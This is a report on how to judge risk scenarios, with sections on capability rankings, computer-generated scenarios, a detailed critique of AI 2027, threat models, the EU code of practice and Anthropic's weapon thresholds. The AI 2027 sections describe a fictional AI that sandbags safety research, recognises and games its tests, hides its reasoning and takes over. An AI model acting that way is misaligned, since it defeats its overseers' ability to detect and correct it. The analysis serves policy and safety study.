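| Do no harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

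Two forms of coordination, institutional mobilisation and joint international action, rank highest under every rule except "decisive only". Under that rule, institutional mobilisation falls to 4% of the 28 scenarios (about one), while cutting off a deployed system leads with 32% (about nine). Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments could start on coordination before they settle their attitude to risk. They suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking the government's contacts with AI companies and allied regulators in advance.

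The advice is sensible and takes few resources to follow, but the ranking behind it is provisional. Mengesha and colleagues did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and rated none more than twice. They say they hold the specific ranking "lightly". The agreement among the five rules is also weaker evidence than it seems. Four of them count a capability even if it helps only partly, so they tend to rank the same broadly useful capabilities highly. The fifth, which requires a major effect, ranks the capabilities in a different order.

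A ranking can also mislead a government into thinking it can work down the list and stop when the money runs out. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, none of which had a substitute. In such a crisis, a government with 11 of them might do little better than one with none. The raters also judged that governments usually couldn't improvise 12 of the 13, so a government would have to prepare them before it knew which crisis was coming.

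### Generating a varied set by computer

Mengesha and colleagues collected their scenarios by hand from published sources. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, describe a program that generates a set. An analyst tells it who the actors are, what they want, how things stand at the start, and which events can happen under which conditions. The program searches through sequences of events up to a chosen length and returns one for each different outcome it can reach. To count as a scenario, a sequence has to pass four tests:

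- It is plausible if every action serves the actor's aims, answers somebody else's action or prepares the way for one that does, and if the events form a single connected story.
- It is internally consistent if no two facts in it contradict each other.
- It is relevant if something the organisation cares about ends up different.
- It is challenging if it doesn't end as the organisation expects.

"Plausible" here means the story makes sense, whether or not there is evidence for it. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate the tests with a simplified version of Shell's oil scenarios. The example allows at most three events, which gives 14 possible sequences, including one in which nothing happens. Only two pass the tests. In one, war breaks out in the Middle East, the United States resupplies Israel, and the oil producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers' cartel splits and the American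 economy grows.

The program rejects a sequence in which war breaks out, the cartel splits and the economy grows, because nobody in it responds to the war. This rule comes from research on computer-generated stories, where an event without consequences is a flaw. It works less well for accidents, which often depend on coincidence. If the only person who can restore a backup happens to be on leave when an agent deletes the archive, her absence prompts nobody to act, but it may be why the records are lost. An analyst would have to make sure the program didn't discard such a story.

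In a larger trial, the program started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. They form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. With at most five events, the program reached eight of these combinations. Five pairs were at war in at least one of the eight. By 1 January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine had not, nor had Russia and the United States. None of the ten pairs that the program kept at peace had gone to war.

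Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But random picking is easy to beat, since Iran was already hostile to Israel and the United States at the start and Russia's relations with Ukraine were tense. Abdelwahed and colleagues also wrote the rules after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not an independent test. They counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, although the program's starting data required at least 280 uses of force by each side in a week.

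The scenarios in a second trial, on shipping, had a clearer omission. Those for the Suez Canal included its blockage in March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

The analyst limits the variety of the program's scenarios by setting the length of the sequences and the list of possible events. In the conflict trial, the program finds five outcomes with sequences of four events and eleven with sequences of seven. It can't use an event that isn't on the list. In Carpenter and colleagues' terms, it can uncover unimagined combinations of familiar events, but someone still has to imagine a new kind of event.

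### How widely to search, and when to stop

The philosopher Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, doubts that scientists are well placed to do this imagining. He distinguishes cold searches, which work through options close to what people already believe, from hot searches, which jump to distant ones. Scientists have good reasons to prefer cold searches. They depend on their peers for jobs and grants, funders like projects with predictable results, and journals favour the core questions of a discipline. In Britain, only three or four in every hundred doctoral students end up with a permanent university post, so few can risk an eccentric project. This may be fine for most of science, but the risks from new technologies have few precedents, and Currie thinks studying them requires hotter searches.

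Currie acknowledges that hot searches can take more resources, and that his definition of creativity doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. The second problem is serious for catastrophe scenarios, because people can invent strange disasters endlessly and there is seldom an experiment to show which ones deserved attention. Currie also warns that a subject so close to a Hollywood film must be discussed carefully in public.

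His more practical idea is that a group can be creative even if its members are not. Cautious researchers who start from widely different places will explore many possibilities between them. In a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, researchers choose between two options without knowing which is better, and the group is more likely to explore both if its members can't see all of one another's results. An agency that wanted a varied set could therefore recruit teams from insurance, medicine and computer security, and keep them from reading one another's scenarios until they had finished. This would help with the risk that all the writers have read the same books, which keeping writers apart from underwriters doesn't reduce.

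An agency can't be sure that it has found every risk. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that it should keep writing scenarios as long as the expected benefit of another one exceeds its cost. The agency can't know that benefit, because it depends on a catastrophe nobody has imagined yet. They accept that the best policy might be never to stop, as long as there are new catastrophes left to imagine. They also expect analysts who speculate to have the greatest advantage early on, if those who don't speculate gradually get better at noticing risks.

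Each new scenario also adds work for the people who assess it. Mengesha and colleagues' matrix with 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells that need five ratings each, so a single rater would have to make 9,100 judgements to complete it. They say the main limit is experts' time, not the supply of scenarios. They are trying out AI models as raters, but would have to check them against human experts before relying on them.

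A long list may also make planners overconfident. After assessing a hundred catastrophes, they may feel that few remain, and Carpenter and colleagues concede that someone who has never speculated might take the unknown risks more seriously. If the list is published, attackers could learn from it, and a hostile AI system might choose a method that isn't on it. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though fewer people could then check them. Mengesha and colleagues avoid much of this problem by describing what governments need to be able to do without explaining how to carry out an attack.

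The set should include extreme scenarios because they can reveal needs that milder ones don't. In the pilot matrix, only scenarios that threatened human existence required the ability to cut off AI models, computing power and infrastructure. But if an analyst treats human extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, and nothing else in the calculation can change the result. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators not to adopt the strictest possible rules just because an exercise concluded with the end of the world. They would use the same exercise to consider how people might best respond.

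### The choice of scenarios

What planners conclude from a scenario set depends heavily on which scenarios it includes. In the 2000s, the US government used 15 national planning scenarios to derive a list of the capabilities it needed. Because twelve of the scenarios were about terrorism, the list leaned towards terrorism too.

Mengesha and colleagues cite this case as a reason to choose scenarios by features fixed in advance. Their method makes the choice visible, but it still depends on the team's judgment. They give every scenario the same weight, so, as they acknowledge, the mix of scenarios in the library determines how much each kind counts. Suppose a capability helps in eight cyberattack scenarios of 28 in total and in no others, which gives it a score of 29%. If the team had divided cyberattacks into two kinds, with eight scenarios each, the same capability might have helped in 16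 of 36 and scored 44%, though the danger would be the same. Attaching probabilities to the scenarios would correct this, but the method is meant for people who can't agree on probabilities.

They also compared their library with five possible futures for 2030 that the British government had published. Every scenario fitted at least two of the five, which they count in the library's favour. But the scenarios fitted "Take-off" much better than "Slow Burn", which only 14% of them matched. A minister who expects slow progress could fairly object that the ranking is mostly about a future the minister doesn't expect.

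A single scenario can change a decision. Suppose the health service adds a fifth incident to its table, in which an agent with too much access slowly alters test results for two years. By the time anyone notices, every offline copy contains the false results, so the copies are useless and the incident costs $50 million. Tighter permissions would have prevented the changes. The offline copy now has a maximum regret of $50 million, the same as the other two measures, although it still works in four of the five incidents. An administrator who wants to limit the worst regret no longer has a reason to prefer it, but one who counts the incidents in which it works still does.

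The fifth incident's place in the table depends on whether an agent could alter results for two years without anyone noticing, which is a question about evidence. The health service doesn't have to examine every scenario this closely. It can repeat the comparison, leaving out one scenario at a time, and focus on those whose removal changes the answer.

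## AI 2027 judged by each standard

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project on 3 April 2025, is a single long story with two endings. It describes, mostly month by month, how a company builds a superintelligent system by the end of 2027. Readers can apply all three standards to it because part of that period has passed and the writers explained much of their reasoning.

### The story

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked on governance at OpenAI. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. His co-writers were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on their tabletop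 exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style.

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to speed up research on the next one. AI 2027 expresses this speedup as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

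| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | OpenBrain releases it to the public |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | OpenBrain keeps it in-house, and China steals it a month later |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | It outperforms the best human programmers |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful |
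| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | It outperforms every human AI researcher and secretly works against the company |

Agent-4 comes under suspicion because copies of it get better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. A whistleblower leaks a memo about this in October. A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, when the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

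In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the American government and then runs much of the economy. In 2029 it makes a deal with DeepCent's system, and people mistake the deal for a peace agreement between their countries. In mid-2030 the two systems' joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee chooses caution and people stay in control.

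### What the writers claim

AI 2027 states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," so its writers chose the truth standard themselves. They also hoped that a complete picture would help people notice questions they had missed, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios. They don't recommend either of the scenario's endings. Kokotajlo and Lifland deny that they were trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and they hope the scenario won't happen.

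Eli Lifland and his co-writers never claimed that the exact story in AI 2027 was likely. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people something specific to examine. The writers aimed for the most plausible story they could tell at their chosen level of detail, which is consistent with the rule that extra detail can't make a story more probable.

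The year in AI 2027's title is somewhat earlier than the writers' median forecasts at publication. Lifland recalls that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, 2027 was only their mode, the single year they considered most likely. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", which arrives in March 2027 in the story, was 2030.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives a 72% chance that the system will arrive after 2027, and her median is in 2029. A reader who took the title as the writers' central forecast would have misunderstood them. They added a note explaining this in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

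### Grading the predictions for 2025

In early 2026 the writers checked their predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

A pace compares how long something took with how long it takes in the scenario. In AI 2027, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, so by a simple count its valuation grew at a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5%.

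Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. The average over all 15 was 75%, but the writers preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't count for almost half of the total. This gave results between 58% and 66%. They were grading their own work, but this choice lowered their grade, and they published the spreadsheet.

AI 2027 and other forecasters both overestimated 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Respondents to a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, and the real figure was 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what those companies actually earned. AI 2027's revenue forecast was more accurate than the survey's.

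Their least certain grade is for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research. After AI 2027 was published, a METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. The writers concluded that their starting estimate had been too high. Their estimate for late 2025 is about what they had originally assumed for early 2025, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, this revision is the main reason uplift scored only 17%. The whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and it puts uplift at 1.9 by the end of 2026. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. But research overall speeds up much less than coding, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

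In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 32 months after publication. At 0.65 times the story's pace, those intervals become about 32 and 49 months, which moves the start to December 2027 and the end to May 2029. The writers expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this moves their dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

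A later preliminary figure was nearer 75%, and in August 2026, when the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came out, the writers judged the pace to be 70 to 90%. By the same simple arithmetic, the rapid progress would begin between March and October 2027. Kokotajlo's own forecast got later during 2025, but the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026 the project titled its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These changes in the writers' expectations are weaker evidence than a graded prediction.

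### Why the grade doesn't cover the endings

The graded claims are about things like test scores, revenue and computing power in 2025. Some of the qualitative ones were easy to get right. For example, AI 2027 describes companies training their systems to follow a written set of rules, which they already did when the scenario came out. The scenario also overestimated the leading company's advantage over its American competitors, which matters later in the story. It put the gap at three to nine months, but the real gap in 2025 was two months at most.

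None of this shows whether an AI system will secretly work against its developers, or what a committee would do about it. The two endings of AI 2027 share every event up to October 2027, so even if every prediction up to then came true, that wouldn't show which ending would follow.

The writers likewise consider their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, because the earlier forecasts mostly extend existing trends. By October 2027 in the scenario, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

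### titotal's critique of the timeline model

AI 2027's date for the superhuman coder came partly from a model of METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. The writers thought the doublings might keep getting faster, and in one version of their model each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

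In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. One objection was to the shape of the curve. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. The next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and the total for any number of doublings can never exceed

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Ten doublings take about 26 months, and a hundred take just under 40. After 40 months the time horizon is infinite. The starting value makes little difference, because a system that starts with half the time horizon needs only one extra doubling, and late doublings take almost no time. titotal argued that the writers gave little reason for choosing such a curve, and that a graph they published didn't match their own model.

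In July 2025 the writers revised the forecast, moving their median a year and a half later, though they still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. In December they replaced the graph, which contained a mistake that also affects the grading. At 80% reliability, the real time horizon has grown 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the original model that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on the faulty graph. The same data can therefore make the scenario look accurate or much too fast, depending on which path is used.

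titotal's objections are to the dates. Someone who accepts all of them can still think that OpenBrain's troubles would unfold in much the same way in 2035.

### Which assumptions produce the takeover

Judging AI 2027 as an imagined model means asking what its outcome depends on. AI 2027 helps readers work this out by explaining many of its assumptions in boxes beside the story and by inviting them to write different versions.

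Speed is one of these assumptions. AI 2027 says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. If everything went five times slower, DeepCent would be ten months behind in October instead of two. OpenBrain could then stop using Agent-4 for several months of tests and still be ahead, so the main argument for continuing to use it would be much weaker.

AI 2027 also assumes that people can't read the systems' reasoning, because from March 2027 OpenBrain's systems reason in long lists of numbers instead of English. The writers accept that this may not happen. They say that if AI systems were still reasoning in mostly honest English when they took over research, people would notice bad aims much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

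AI 2027 attributes Agent-4's dishonesty to its training: OpenBrain can check honesty only in a narrow range of tasks, so training elsewhere rewards answers that merely look honest. This doesn't fully explain the takeover, because Agent-3 is dishonest for the same reason and has no plan to take over anything. Agent-4 also needs lasting aims that its copies share and will deceive people to pursue. AI 2027 says that researchers don't agree about which goals advanced systems will have, and that the story uses one specific hypothesis because it had to be concrete. In Walton's terms, Agent-4's hostility is at least partly a primary truth. Readers can learn from the story what such a system might do, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

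The committee's vote is invented. If two of the six members who voted to continue had changed their minds, the story would have taken the other branch. The vote might also have gone differently if someone in the story had caught Agent-4 doing something as obvious as the attack on Hugging Face.

Comparing the two endings of AI 2027 does not isolate the effect of the vote, because the writers had a different aim for each. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending with a good outcome in mind, and found it harder. The slowdown ending shows one way people might keep control after a cautious vote, but not that they usually would.

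Other parts of the story matter less. AI 2027 claims that the race ending would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Once Agent-5's successor controls most factories and weapons and has no rival, the story doesn't depend on it using biological weapons in particular.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published a rival view the same month in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new tool, and adopt it cautiously where mistakes would be serious. They think people can stay in control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

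The early part of *AI 2027* is mostly compatible with slow adoption, because the main user of OpenBrain's systems is OpenBrain. A hospital that takes ten years to buy an AI system doesn't slow Agent-3's research. But the scenario's race ending requires very fast adoption. Most senior officials rely on Agent-5 within months, and by the end of 2028 it is managing the production of weapons and of a million new robots a month. If the armed forces and factory owners took ten years to trust it, Agent-5 would have to gain power another way, such as by hacking.

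The two pictures differ at least on how much AI can speed up AI research inside a company and on how soon people will give a capable system real authority. Someone who agreed with Kokotajlo on the first and with Narayanan and Kapoor on the second would expect very powerful systems that control rather little for some time.

Events in 2025 didn't clearly favour either side. The scenario's agents for that year are impressive but unreliable, and few people use them, as one would also expect of a normal technology. A more useful measure would be the time between a system becoming able to do a job and organisations letting it do that job without a person's approval. In *AI 2027* this time is only months.

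### Attention and better decisions

*AI 2027* clearly got attention. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Later that month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee that deals with disaster management, according to the AI Futures Project's blog.

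By the planning standard, attention from politicians counts for little until it leads somebody to make a better decision. A vice president can read a scenario and change nothing, and senators may invite a witness because they already agree with him. The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises based on its scenarios for people from universities, technology and public policy, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *AI Futures Project*. These exercises come closer to meeting the standard, but a list of participants doesn't show what they learned or did afterwards.

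There is more evidence about the writers themselves. They report that the research and exercises forced them to be more specific than people usually are in such discussions, and gave them a better sense of the choices involved. In July 2026 they published a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, with recommendations of their own. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that they want a deal between the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Working on scenarios may well have improved their thinking, but the evidence for that is their own account, and nobody can yet say whether their advice is good.

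### Testing a policy inside the story

The AI Futures Project has also proposed using written scenarios to test policies. An analyst adds a proposed rule to the story and works out how each actor would respond. *AI 2027* contains a small example. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only releases to outside customers as deployment, so it uses Agent-3 internally for months without the British government knowing.

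Suppose a government is considering a law that requires outside testing before a company releases a model. In the story, outside evaluators test Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version for the public, a week before its release. The law would not cover Agent-4, because OpenBrain never releases it. A law that also covered internal use would apply to Agent-4, but it might still fail because Agent-4 can recognize OpenBrain's tests, which are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and behaves well during them. The law would also have to require tests that resemble the system's real work.

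A policy that fails such a test usually has a real weakness. The gap in the British agreement would be worth closing even if superintelligence never arrived, since a company could use any dangerous model internally. A pass is less informative, because the analyst may only have fitted the policy to one story. It would help to test the same law in Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, where companies would pay for many tests of systems that were never going to seize power, though they might also find ordinary faults earlier. If the law seemed worth its cost in both pictures, a government could enact it without first choosing between them.

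### Effects on public debate

Published scenarios also reach people who will never take part in an exercise. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that stories about AI risk narrow the range of policies people consider. They compared texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress and little regulation; and the DAIR Institute, which emphasises present harms such as surveillance and exploitation. They argue that all three treat the path of AI as largely fixed, and that this leads people towards central control, no regulation, or in some cases the belief that reform is useless.

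They read only one text from each group, and reading a text can't show how it affected any law. *AI 2027* wasn't among the three, and its two endings make it less fatalistic than their description suggests. But both endings follow the same race between two countries. By the time the committee meets, a treaty looks extreme and unlikely, and European governments learn about Agent-4 from the newspapers. A reader who accepts this background may focus on how the committee should vote and never ask whether governments could prevent the race. The writers later addressed that question directly by proposing an international deal.

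Another worry is that a vivid danger takes attention away from duller ones. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) starts from the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one thing leaves less worry for others. Agar and Vilaça think that Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, makes people worry too much about superintelligence and too little about climate change, a less exciting threat. Douthat's introduction to his interview with Kokotajlo fits this rather well, since one of his opening questions is when Skynet will be fully operational.

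Agar and Vilaça don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate nobody can say that people worry about it too much. They also don't measure whether people who worry more about AI worry less about the climate. More usefully, they distinguish between people worrying more because they have new evidence about a threat and people worrying more because of something that isn't evidence, such as a good film.

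*AI 2027* gives readers both evidence and vivid detail. The trend in METR's time horizon is evidence, and a reader who hadn't heard of it has grounds to change her mind. The race ending also includes swarms of insect-sized drones that poison soldiers before anyone notices the drones. They make the story more frightening, and since imagining an event can make it seem more likely, they may also make the story more convincing. Removing them wouldn't change how it ends.

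## Which standard fits which risk claim and decision

The health-service story might be meant to make any of six claims, and no single standard fits them all. The table matches each claim with the standard that should mainly decide whether it holds. The examples are real, and two of the claims in them have already failed.

| Claim | Main standard | It fails if | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| This could happen | Truth, without a number | known facts rule it out, or nobody can say how it would happen | Collapsing ice cliffs in Antarctica could raise sea levels by more than a metre by 2100 |
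| It would happen by this mechanism | Truth, step by step | one of the steps doesn't work | Oil exporters who couldn't spend more income would hold back supply (Shell, 1972) |
| If X, then Y | Model, plus the truth of the principles used | X holds and Y doesn't | The IPCC's projected warming under RCP4.5 |
| It has this probability or date | Truth, with a number | similar forecasts have a poor record, or it contradicts the forecaster's other estimates | Carlsmith's "more than 10%" by 2070 |
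| These are all the ways it could happen | Truth, judged by the search | somebody finds a serious way that isn't listed | Cappelen and colleagues' four ways to survive AI, to which Dung added a fifth |
| We would be ready for it | Planning | people cope badly when something happens | British plans for pandemic influenza, before Covid-19 |

### What the other standards add

A scenario meant to show that something could happen only has to pass Katzav's test for a real possibility, and how frightening it is doesn't affect whether it passes. Working through the scenario as a model helps, because a reader may find a step that couldn't occur, such as an agent deleting files on a disk it can't write to.

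A claim about mechanism needs evidence for each step, which the outcome alone can't provide. A flood that destroys a hospital's archive doesn't support a scenario in which an AI agent destroys it. The mechanism in that scenario may still be right even if no archive is ever lost, because somebody may have blocked it in time. Planners also need evidence for each step, because money spent on blocking the wrong one is wasted.

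The model standard is most useful for conditionals, claims of the form "if X, then Y". Nobody has to show that X is likely, although a planner will want to know how likely it is before paying for anything. Claims that a safety measure would work are also conditionals. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that AI developers could take. Between 70% and 91% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. This is informed opinion, which is weaker evidence than a trial of the measure would be.

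Only some decisions require a probability. An insurer can't set a premium without one, but a hospital choosing between flood barriers and an offline copy of its data may need only a rough limit on the probability. A scenario's success in an exercise shouldn't count as evidence that it is likely, because imagining an event can make it seem more likely.

Evidence for the routes on a list does little to show that the list is complete. Completeness is better judged by who searched for routes, how different their starting points were, and whether further searches still find new ones. An exercise that trains nobody can still improve the list if a participant thinks of a route the organisers missed.

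The best test of readiness is an emergency that differs from the one people rehearsed. Britain's influenza plans rested on a true claim, that an influenza pandemic could happen, but they still left the country poorly prepared for Covid-19.

### One credible path, or no missing path

People use threat models to justify precautions and to argue that a system is safe. One credible path to harm can justify a precaution, but a safety claim needs evidence that the threat model omits no serious path, which is much harder to get.

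A health service deciding whether to buy an offline copy of its archive needs only one believable way for an agent to delete the records. The company that sells the agent and promises that it can't destroy an archive has to deal with every possible route, including excess permissions, passwords in shared folders and badly written rules about old files. If the company finds ten routes and closes nine, the remaining one is still a reason to buy the copy. Even if it closes all ten, its promise depends on there being no others.

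The company can avoid listing every route if it finds a step that all of them share. For example, every route might require the agent to write to the archive. If the agent's account can't do that, and the agent can't get or influence any other account, all the routes are blocked, including any the company hasn't listed. But the company's promise now depends on this one barrier, and a single forgotten password could break it by giving the agent access to another account.

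A precaution has to rest on a credible path to harm, because merely imaginable paths could justify opposite precautions. For example, imagining that an AI agent deletes an archive gives a reason to avoid agents, but it is just as possible to imagine a tired administrator deleting it, which would be a reason to use them.

How much evidence a precaution needs also depends on its cost. An offline copy that costs $1 million is worth buying if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing a $50 million loss. A ban on agents that costs the health service $25 million would need more than a 50% chance of preventing the same loss. Beard, Rowe and Fox begin *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* with the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than claims with less at stake. This is good advice for drastic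 measures, but applying it to cheap ones would leave people least protected against the worst outcomes, for which evidence is often hardest to get.

Precautions can also be dangerous. Bostrom has argued that some future technologies might make extremely thorough surveillance and policing necessary. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. They use the term "response risk" for the danger that a response to a catastrophe does more harm than good. Someone who proposes worldwide surveillance therefore has to identify a credible path to catastrophe and also argue that the surveillance is safe, in the sense that it wouldn't open a serious path to another catastrophe.

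### If-then commitments and the EU's code

AI developers use threat models in if-then commitments, which state in advance that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will apply certain safeguards or hold the model back. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* is a template for a document that sets out such commitments. It describes tiers of risk that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The tier for cyberattacks covers models that can carry out attacks of a given sophistication on their own. To decide whether a risk is unacceptable, a developer following the template considers test results, threat models, the scale and probability of the harm, and a safety margin for uncertainty.

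The developer relies on the threat model twice. To decide that an ability is dangerous enough to need a tier, it needs one credible path from that ability to serious harm. When it later announces that a new model is below the tier and can go without the safeguards, it is claiming that the model is safe.

A safety margin helps with only some of the ways this claim can be wrong. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer adds safeguards at 30%. The margin helps if the test somewhat underestimates the model, but not if the danger comes from something no task covers, such as hundreds of copies working together. The November 2025 version of the METR template also calls for open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour, which might reveal such a danger.

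The European Union has made scenarios part of its rules. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Developers who sign the code's safety and security chapter first list the large-scale, or "systemic", risks from their model. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they then commit to "developing systemic risk scenarios for each identified systemic risk". After that they test the AI, and model and estimate each risk, partly to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

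The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's duties are mandatory and have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model.

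Signatories write scenarios for risks they have already identified, so whether the scenarios cover every important risk depends on the earlier search for risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard for testing against foreseeable harms, and a harm that nobody foresaw would get no scenario.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) places the heavier burden of proof on claims of safety. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can show that a risk is "conclusively ruled out". Taken literally, hardly any test could meet this condition, but it is reasonable for a model that plainly lacks an ability the risk depends on.

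### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to make novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), a report on the model's tests, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

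Anthropic can treat CB-1 as reached without proving that an amateur could make a weapon with the model's help. According to its *System card* (2025), Anthropic took the same approach with Claude Opus 4, releasing it under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave dangerous help. If the danger turns out to be smaller than Anthropic feared, the main harm will be that biologists had harmless questions blocked.

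Precautions can block a large number of harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, because too many of them were harmless. It still blocked work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic thus kept the precaution only for requests with the most credible path to harm.

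Anthropic supports its CB-2 judgement, which is a claim of safety, by looking for a step that every route to a novel weapon shares. It says that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still has several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human expertise. If every route requires such expertise, Anthropic doesn't have to list the routes.

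This reasoning has two weak points. First, it relies on a comparison with an earlier model, so if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 for the same reason. Second, small differences add up. In a series of ten models, each 3% more capable than the one before, the last is about 30% more capable than the first, even though each step is small. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi noticed a related problem with an earlier release. Anthropic judged Opus 5 roughly as capable as its larger models but gave it lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5, and thezvi asked why Fable 5 needed the stricter ones.

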